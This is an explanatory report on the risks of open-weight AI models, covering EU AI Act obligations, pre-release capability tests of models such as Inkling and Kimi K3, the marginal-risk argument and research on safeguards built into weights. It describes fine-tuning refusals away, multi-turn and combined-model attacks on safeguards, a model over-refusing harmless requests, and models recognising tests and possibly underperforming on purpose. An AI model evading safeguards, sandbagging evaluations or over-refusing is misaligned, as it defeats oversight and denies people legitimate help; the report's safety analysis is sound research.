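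In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, which banned military use, but it couldn't take back the copy. A few days later, Meta announced an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors. In effect, the ban let Meta choose which law-abiding organisations could use Llama for military work, but it did not stop an army willing to ignore it.

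Meta also relies on other people to report violations. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting misuse and unlicensed use of Llama. Outsiders can report a company that openly sells a prohibited product, but they rarely know what someone runs in private.

Limits on use are better at preventing accidents than deliberate misuse. An electricity company's lawyers would probably notice the ban on critical infrastructure and keep Muse Spark Open out of the control room, where a mistake could cut off power to a city. Reputable hosts can also enforce a ban by closing a customer's account, but a criminal who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves has neither lawyers nor a host to stop them.

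### What the EU exemption covers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, each provider has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to regulators on request;
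- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The exemption for free and open-source models lifts the first two duties, as well as the requirement that providers outside the EU appoint a representative there. Open weights do least to satisfy the two remaining duties, because the published files don't list what the developer trained the model on.

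To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids distribution, restricts companies above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial licences for particular uses. A licence may still require credit to the developer and include narrow, proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public.

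The guidelines are therefore stricter than the Open Source Initiative about money in one sense, but the Commission would accept some restrictions on use, while the initiative doesn't approve any software licence that restricts fields of use. Both reject Llama's 700-million-user limit. The Act also doesn't require the training code or detailed data information that the initiative's definition requires.

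The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities are among the most advanced and could cause serious harm across the EU. Constantin observes that frontier releases fall into this category. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

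Providers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act's introductory text says that openness is not enough to excuse a provider from these duties. It also says that compliance can be harder to ensure after an open release, so early notice of such models is especially valuable to regulators. An open licence makes a model easier to inspect, but someone still has to pay for the inspection, and a problem found after release may be impossible to fix in copies already downloaded.

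### Applying the exemption to Inkling and Kimi K3

A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Using the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

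That is just above the threshold, so if the estimate is right, the law presumes that Inkling poses systemic risk and the exemption doesn't apply. Thinking Machines Lab could try to rebut the presumption with an argument like its claim that Inkling is not among the most capable models available. Apart from the question of systemic risk, Inkling's Apache licence would meet the Commission's conditions unless its separate use policy is binding and goes beyond narrow safety restrictions.

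Kimi K3 fails on its licence alone, because large hosts must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. It is also very likely to be above the threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, it would cross the line after

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Digital Applied reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for the much smaller K2.5, and Inkling was trained on almost three times as many. K3 could stay below the threshold only if it was trained on unusually little data for such a large model.

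Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold too. Franzen reports that Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. That training run would reach the threshold if each chip averaged about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, only around a fifth of its maximum speed at 16-bit precision.

The exemption is more useful to developers of smaller models. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Even if it uses all its parameters for every token, Meta would have to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, leaving aside the computation used to produce its training material. Meta can therefore probably claim the exemption for Glimmer. It cannot do so for Muse Spark Open, however much computation that model's training used, because of the licence's commercial terms.

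For the largest models, a developer gains almost nothing under the Act by choosing Apache 2.0 over a custom licence. Thinking Machines Lab and Moonshot probably have the same duties in Europe, although Thinking Machines Lab lets hosts sell its model freely and Moonshot requires an agreement.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, so they cover all 2026 releases. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September 2026, Constantin described the exemption and its limit in the same terms as the original Act.

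A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. By Robinson's account, Cursor used about three times as much computation on Composer 2 as was used to train the Kimi model it is based on. That would put Cursor well over the threshold and make it a provider if it offers the model in Europe. Its duties would cover only its own changes, but it could not claim the open-source exemption because it has not released Composer's weights.

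## Tests for dangerous abilities before release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous behaviour. The developer of a closed model can test it with the safeguards customers will face, which are the model's refusals, the filters around it and the staff who close accounts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and fine-tune the refusals away, so its developer has to test what the model can do once it no longer refuses anything.

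### Testing with the refusals gone

A model that refuses to answer a question about growing a dangerous virus scores zero on it, even if it could answer correctly. Testers therefore make a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and give it the same questions.

Developers of closed models also test for dangerous abilities, but they have more ways to respond to a bad result, such as adding monitoring on their own servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that gets the same result for an open model can weaken the ability, keep the model closed, or release it and hope that safeguards trained into the weights will survive fine-tuning.

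OpenAI ran the best-known early test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025). The researchers tested a version that complied with every request. They also trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it at biology, using tasks with a web browser, and at hacking, using puzzles. They reasoned that a serious attacker would try the same, and that OpenAI would probably do it better because it had its own training software and experts.

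The worst-case version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It did better than other open models in biology, but usually only slightly. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release the model.

The study showed that a developer could estimate an upper limit on a model's abilities before releasing it, and that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold even after a determined effort to raise its abilities. The results are weak evidence about the open models of 2026. By April of that year, Kimi K2.6 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, the successor to o3. The gpt-oss models also handle only text, so the study didn't test abilities that depend on images or audio.

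#### Inkling

Thinking Machines ran three kinds of test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, including fine-tuning tests whose framework it credits to OpenAI.

Its internal tests had three parts. The first measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second checked how they responded to direct requests for harmful content and to harmful tasks that involved software tools. The third presented harmful requests alongside harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. Without the harmless requests, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The company found that its models' results in all three parts were in line with those of other open-weight models.

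Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on how the model should behave.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was under test.

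According to Thinking Machines, none of the testers found that Inkling had abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow. Where they tested its safeguards, they didn't find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

Finally, the company made helpful-only variants of both models and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. It reports that these variants provided no new uplift (extra help towards causing harm) and were comparable to existing open models.

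The tests were broad, but the company has published few of the scores. Its model card gives scores for refusals, which an attacker can remove, but none for the helpful-only variants. On FORTRESS, which includes harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, Inkling scored 78.0%. Other open models ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 77.6% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, while the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. But Fable 5's caution also led it to score only 55.1% on the harmless requests, compared with 95.9% for Inkling.

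On StrongREJECT, another refusal test, every model on the card scored at least 98%. Such scores depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Meta built a tougher version of StrongREJECT in which another AI acts as the attacker and keeps changing its approach over several turns of conversation. This attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark and 31.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model that Meta compared. Thinking Machines Lab admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play.

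The company's conclusion is still plausible, because stronger open models were available when Inkling came out. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 82.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Inkling scored 63.8%. Outsiders can also check the conclusion by making their own helpful-only variant, which they can't do with a closed model. But they can do this only after the release, when it is too late to withhold the model.

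### Kimi K3's test by two governments

*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot's model by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two bodies published it on 23 July 2026, a week after K3 went on sale and four days before the weights were released.

Their main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network. An AI agent starts with access to the network and must work through 32 steps across four sections and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. The other test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The agent is given each weakness and must write code that exploits it.

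| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | "Significantly" higher |
| Full control of the target in ExploitBench (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

GLM-5.2 had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model in June. K3 was clearly ahead of it but clearly behind the best closed models.

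K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so the institutes could measure its offensive abilities without first removing its refusals, and anyone else can do the same. The institutes don't mention giving K3 extra training in hacking, which OpenAI had given gpt-oss, so the scores are better read as a minimum than as a worst case.

One success in ten attempts is also a very imprecise measurement. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% success rate could be useful to an attacker with many possible targets. If an attack reused stored text as much as the earlier climate-modelling run did, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost about $36, and ten attempts would cost about $360.

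The simulation is easier than a real attack in some important ways. It has no active defenders or defensive software, it doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alarms, and its builders made sure there was a route through the network. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Breaking into a bank would be much harder, but many small organisations have poor defences.

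The gap between K3 and the best closed models probably understates how much K3 adds for an attacker. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the versions on sale have them on. Those safeguards may block a criminal's request or report the account. K3 is weaker but does neither, so it could be more useful to a criminal.

The institutes call the assessment preliminary. It covers only cyber abilities, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Moonshot had already announced that it would release the weights by 27 July, and four days would have left little time to retrain the model. The assessment was more useful as a warning to people who defend computer systems than as a check on whether to release the model.

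### What changed between Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Meta's case is unusual because the company published a detailed risk assessment of a closed model, then released a later version of it. In April 2026 Meta judged that Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities probably reached the "high risk" category of its safety framework before safeguards were applied. It rated cyber risk and the risk of losing control of the model "moderate or lower".

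Some of the tests covered what Meta calls high-risk bottlenecks, abilities that could help someone use chemical or biological weapons. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on these tests.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
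| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark was far ahead of two of the open models but about level with the third. If the only question was what it would add to existing open models, there was a fair case for releasing its weights in April. Meta instead asked whether the model was dangerous in itself and decided that it needed safeguards.

Those safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter people who persistently sought harmful help, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. With them in place, Meta lowered its rating of the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy. The refusal scores in the report, such as 98.0% on a biological test and 99.4% on a chemical one, come from Muse Spark as Meta deployed it, so they may overstate how often the weights alone would refuse. Meta's announcement of the model,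 *Introducing Muse Spark*, also credited the removal of some material from the training data. Downloaded copies keep the effect of that removal, but the April assessment already reflected it, because it evaluated the model after training, and still found the risk probably high.

In its July *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" in cyber abilities either, before safeguards were applied. The model it released in October was the next version, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

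Meta wrote in October that Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met the release thresholds in its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will be "available soon". It gives no scores for dangerous abilities and doesn't mention the April rating.

Several changes could explain how a family of models went from probably high risk to fit for release:

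- Meta may have made the open version less capable in chemistry and biology, for example by removing more material from its training data. This would be the most reassuring explanation, because the improvement would be hard to reverse.
- It may have counted the extra safety training as a safeguard. That would be reassuring only if the training is hard to undo by fine-tuning.
- It may have changed its thresholds, or started to take into account what other open models can do. Kimi K3 came out between the two assessments, so the second comparison would have been easier to pass in October than in April.

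The announcement mentions only the extra safety training. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, provided tools for further training of Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so users could easily change the model's behaviour. Comparing a helpful-only variant's scores on the three bottleneck tests with the April scores would help considerably to show which explanation is right.

Meta had an easier decision with Muse Glimmer, its small open model from August. The model's card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower", and gives ratings that Meta inferred for cyber risk and loss of control. Inferring ratings would be much harder to justify for Muse Spark Open, because a model as small as Muse Glimmer is less likely to be dangerous.

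### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The argument runs as follows:

1. A release is dangerous only if it lets people do harm that they couldn't otherwise have done, or makes that harm easier.
2. People can already download models that are about as capable as this one, and nobody can take those models back.
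3. Withholding this model would therefore prevent little harm, while giving up the benefits of releasing it.

A model's ability to explain something that is on the first page of a web search isn't a reason to withhold the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone who claims a danger from open models should compare it with what attackers can do without them, and take existing defences into account. They found that most research at the time hadn't done enough to establish the added risk.

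The second step depends on facts that testers can check, but it involves comparing more than abilities. Thinking Machines accepts that it is "important but not sufficient" for a model not to advance the limits of dangerous ability. It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model no more capable than its rivals could still add risk by running on cheaper machines.

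#### Many small steps

The main objection to comparing a new model with what already exists is that each release changes the comparison. The next developer can compare its model with a more dangerous one, so a series of releases could add a great deal of risk even if each adds only a little.

The K3 assessment gives a sense of how quickly this could happen. The best open model reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average in June, and K3 reached step 17 in July. Two more gains of that size would bring an open model to step 29, past the 28.5 that the best US models averaged in July, and each release would be no more than six steps ahead of the last. This is only an illustration, because the steps aren't equally difficult, but the two open models came out a short time apart.

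The strength of the objection depends on how much extra risk a developer tolerates. Suppose developers release a model only if its dangerous ability is at most m above that of the best open model. After n releases, the best open model's dangerous ability can be up to n × m above its starting level. If m is zero, it can't grow. Words such as "material" and "substantially" allow this growth because they leave room for small increases. Wallace and colleagues, for example, accepted that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models.

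A strict rule with no margin wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because one developer who ignores the rule can raise the baseline for everyone else. Inkling probably didn't raise the baseline, since stronger open models already existed. K3 did raise it in cyber abilities, so a company that releases a model as strong as K3 can now truthfully argue that its model adds little.

#### Replies to the objection

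Defenders of the marginal argument can reply that a developer controls only its own release. Withholding Inkling would not have removed GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer. This reply is good for a company whose model is weaker than those already available, but poor for the company with the most capable model, because its release raises the baseline. The reply also leaves open whether the baseline is already too high.

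They can also point out that defences improve between releases. If companies use each open model to find and repair their own weaknesses, harm need not rise as much as ability does. Thinking Machines makes a version of this argument, saying that defenders already contend with models at or above Inkling's level. But defenders can contend with an attack and still fail to stop it. The argument is stronger for software, which companies can sometimes repair in days, than for biology, where a new vaccine or a stock of protective equipment takes much longer. Even for software, the weeks between GLM-5.2 and K3 would have been too short for many organisations to catch up.

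A third reply is to keep the marginal comparison but add a fixed limit. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it checked gpt-oss against its own "High" threshold as well as against other open models. A fixed limit prevents small increases in risk from adding up indefinitely. The drawback is that once another developer has released a model above the limit, a careful developer would have to withhold a similar model even if it adds no further risk, and users would turn to the less careful developer's model instead.

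Neither test can replace the other. The marginal comparison shows what a developer's own release would change, while testing against a fixed limit measures how much danger has built up in total. The total matters more to governments, since they can act on all developers at once, for example by requiring tests or staged releases.

### What a test before release can miss

A developer tests a model once, with the methods available at the time, but people may use the weights for years. The most obvious gap in such testing is later fine-tuning. A user can spend more on further training than the developer spent on the original model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Few criminals could afford that, but a government could. OpenAI's study came closest to covering this risk, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be good at dangerous tasks, not just willing to attempt them. Thinking Machines describes its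 variants as optimised to comply, which makes them a weaker test if an attacker would also teach the model new skills.

Better tools around a model can also make it more capable without any change to its weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a set-up in which several copies of Muse Spark work together. This set-up scored 93.7% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, compared with 87.3% for the ordinary version, so it gave about half as many wrong answers. The improvement did not move the model into a higher risk category, but a similar one could do so for a model closer to the threshold. Similarly, K3 might have got further in the simulated attack with better supporting software or more than 100 million tokens.

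Attackers can also combine models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that a weak model that doesn't refuse harmful requests and a strong model that does could together complete harmful tasks that neither managed alone. The strong model received only requests that looked harmless. A developer that tests its open model alone, as in all four cases here, would miss this. The risk also grows after release, even if nobody changes the weights, because the closed models that people can pair with the open one keep improving.

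Harms specific to images and audio have had less attention than weapons and hacking. Since these models produce only text, the main concern is what they can work out from real pictures and voices, rather than their ability to fake them. A helpful-only variant might identify where someone took a photograph, search hours of recorded calls for a person's opinions, or explain from a picture why an experiment failed. Some weapons tests cover this last ability. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Muse Spark scored 49.7, uses images in its questions about laboratory problems. Neither Thinking Machines nor Meta describes a comparable test for tracking people.

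The 17-language test of Inkling covers images and audio, but it mainly measures whether the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, so readers can learn little from it about a copy that no longer refuses. The comparison with other models is weakest for audio. Inkling's model card gives audio scores for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro but for no other open model, so readers can't tell how much Inkling adds to what people could already download.

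Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common and could let dangerous abilities go undetected. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. In follow-up work, Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. In Meta's own tests of those abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was underperforming on purpose. But Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

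Security specialists can reduce some of these problems by testing models independently. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model showed solid basic knowledge of hacking on short tasks, while Meta's report gives it a score of zero on Irregular's longer, multi-stage scenarios. This gap is reassuring for now, but further training and better tools tend to close such gaps, and after an open release the developer cannot control who provides that training or those tools.

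## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can easily undo its trained refusals, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. They have tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the model so that harmful fine-tuning fails, and confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete before release.

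None of these methods makes recovery impossible, because someone with enough suitable data can teach a model what it lacks. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance, usually as the amount of further training an attacker needs. Most researchers use a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, such as medicine or general biology.

### Filtering the training data

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. If that text never covers a subject, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the model the subject from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/140 of Inkling's size.

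Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the documents passed. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, then selected which of the rest to remove. This second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

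The researchers trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data, using 550 billion tokens for each model. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that border on biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone and added a version that scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

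The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. They also still lacked this knowledge after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid the other protections. Most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm, but they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

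An attack of ten thousand steps is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50. Finding the right text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That figure overstates an attacker's costs, because an attacker wouldn't need the test questions, but dangerous instructions would be harder to collect than the fairly harmless material in WMDP.

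In some fields, the data removed from training is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, without any viral proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored the lost ability. Even for the largest model, the computing cost only $47 to $79. In that model, most of the damage from filtering to predictions about mutations was in retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed.

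#### Filtering words instead of documents

If a gardening article mentions *E. coli* in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just the relevant words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two methods on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted subject.

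The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its performance dropped slightly in biology but was unaffected in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a subject. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

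In this experiment, the token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, probably because it could easily tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. This suggests that a filtered model can still learn to recognise dangerous questions.

#### When the user supplies the missing facts

Models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A user could similarly paste in a scientific paper or connect the model to a search engine.

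O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little danger in such cases, because a person who can search for the answer doesn't need the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues are less sure in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows biology may also search better. If so, filtering would still offer some protection against a user with a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models. The passage experiment can't settle it, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the passage. Planning laboratory work from dozens of scattered papers would be a much harder test.

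### Training the model to resist

Other methods start with a finished model and try to make its dangerous knowledge hard to recover. One of them, TAR, simulates an attack many times. Each time, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material, measures what the copy learned, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate, and because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

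One safeguard tested was circuit breaking. The developer runs harmful and harmless texts through the model and records its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Further training keeps the activations for harmless text unchanged and pushes those for harmful text in an unrelated direction, so that the model can no longer use them. A stronger version also disturbs the activations during training to provoke harmful answers, then trains the model not to give them.

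Before anyone tampered with the model, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge about as well as filtering did, with similarly small effects on general ability. Unlike filtering, it also made the model struggle to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But fine-tuning removed circuit breaking's protection much faster than filtering's. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, although no combination worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then put the dangerous information in the prompt.

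Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best methods last only several hundred training steps. A likely reason is that developers train and test against a narrow range of attacks, while an outsider can change the data or the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

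#### Starting during pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggest that resistance training might work better if it began during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried a simple version of this on models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens, and then trained against some of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which adjust the weights to make the next token of a text more likely, they took one step that made the next token of a removed document less likely.

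They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for the largest size were:

| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with reverse training | 2.09 million |

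The reverse steps barely affected the model's predictions of general text. They hurt its performance on biology questions somewhat more than document filtering alone did, but less than RMU or token filtering did.

A twentyfold improvement is impressive for such a simple method, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen books, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical questions, the method also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer attack.

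### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A company that also wants to offer vaccine researchers a version that has it would have to train a second model. Modular training is meant to produce both versions at once.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an early version of such a safeguard by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and biology articles could change only those weights. For articles clearly on other subjects, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Articles whose subject was unclear could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

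The model then needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering, but the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

The main advantage of reserving part of the model for biology is that this tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part specialises in biology, training on unlabelled biology articles mostly changes that part too. Labelling mistakes are common. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

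#### Several modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects. The researchers trained their main model, which had 800 million parameters, on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

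Each layer had a large core and four small modules, one per subject. The training worked as follows:

1. For a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both processed the text. The module always learned from it, while the core learned from it only half the time.
2. For a batch of general text, the core always learned. One time in five, a randomly chosen module was active as well, so that the core would work with or without modules.
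3. After training, the researchers could remove any combination of modules, giving 16 possible versions of the model.

Removing a module suppressed the model's knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did. General ability and performance on the remaining subjects stayed close to those of a model trained on all the data. Training the modular model took no more computation than training an ordinary one, whereas producing five filtered versions took five times as much. The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them.

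When half the training data had no labels, the modular model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, so modular training worked much better when labels were missing. But an ordinary model has already learned a fair amount by the 60% point, so the removal was only partial.

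The evidence on tamper resistance is weaker because the researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the text used to attack the *Deep Ignorance* models. The modular model resisted this fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data and much better than one that had gone through unlearning. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the missing ability.

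They repeated the experiment with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and resistance seemed to improve with size. However, the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew, so some improvement was to be expected. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

A developer could delete the risky modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model for approved customers. This would suit a company like Meta, which already sells one model and gives away another. A company that wants only an open version would gain less, because filtering the training data also requires just one training run. Anthropic, which co-developed the method and so has an interest in it, mentioned the research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

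The developer would also have to keep the deleted modules secret, because switching one back on restores the ability in full. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant.

### Why biology may be easier to remove than hacking

Much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagent to use and under what conditions. Thinking Machines suggests that a model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning, so a developer could withhold them without affecting ordinary use. The company calls this a hypothesis and an open research question.

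Hacking depends more on general skills. To attack a program, a model has to read code, find mistakes and write software that exploits them. A coding assistant needs the same skills to find and fix bugs. A developer that filtered out everything useful to an attacker would have a poor coding model, and coding is one of the main uses of models like Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering precise scientific facts out of the training data worked in their experiments, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get models that reliably resisted attack. A model doesn't need rare facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, so removing documents does little to prevent either.

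The difference between biology and hacking is plausible but largely untested, because most experiments have dealt only with biology or medicine. The modular model is an exception, but its cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and the researchers measured how well it predicted such papers, not whether it could carry out attacks. Its core also learned from ordinary code, so taking out the cybersecurity module may remove some information about published attacks but leave the model able to find a flaw in a program. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

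In the medical experiments, the models also got worse at biology questions, which overlap with medicine. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field seems to give more lasting protection than removing a narrow topic. However, removing a whole field also takes the most away from doctors and researchers. A capable model might work out some missing facts from related material, and this becomes more likely as models get better at reasoning.

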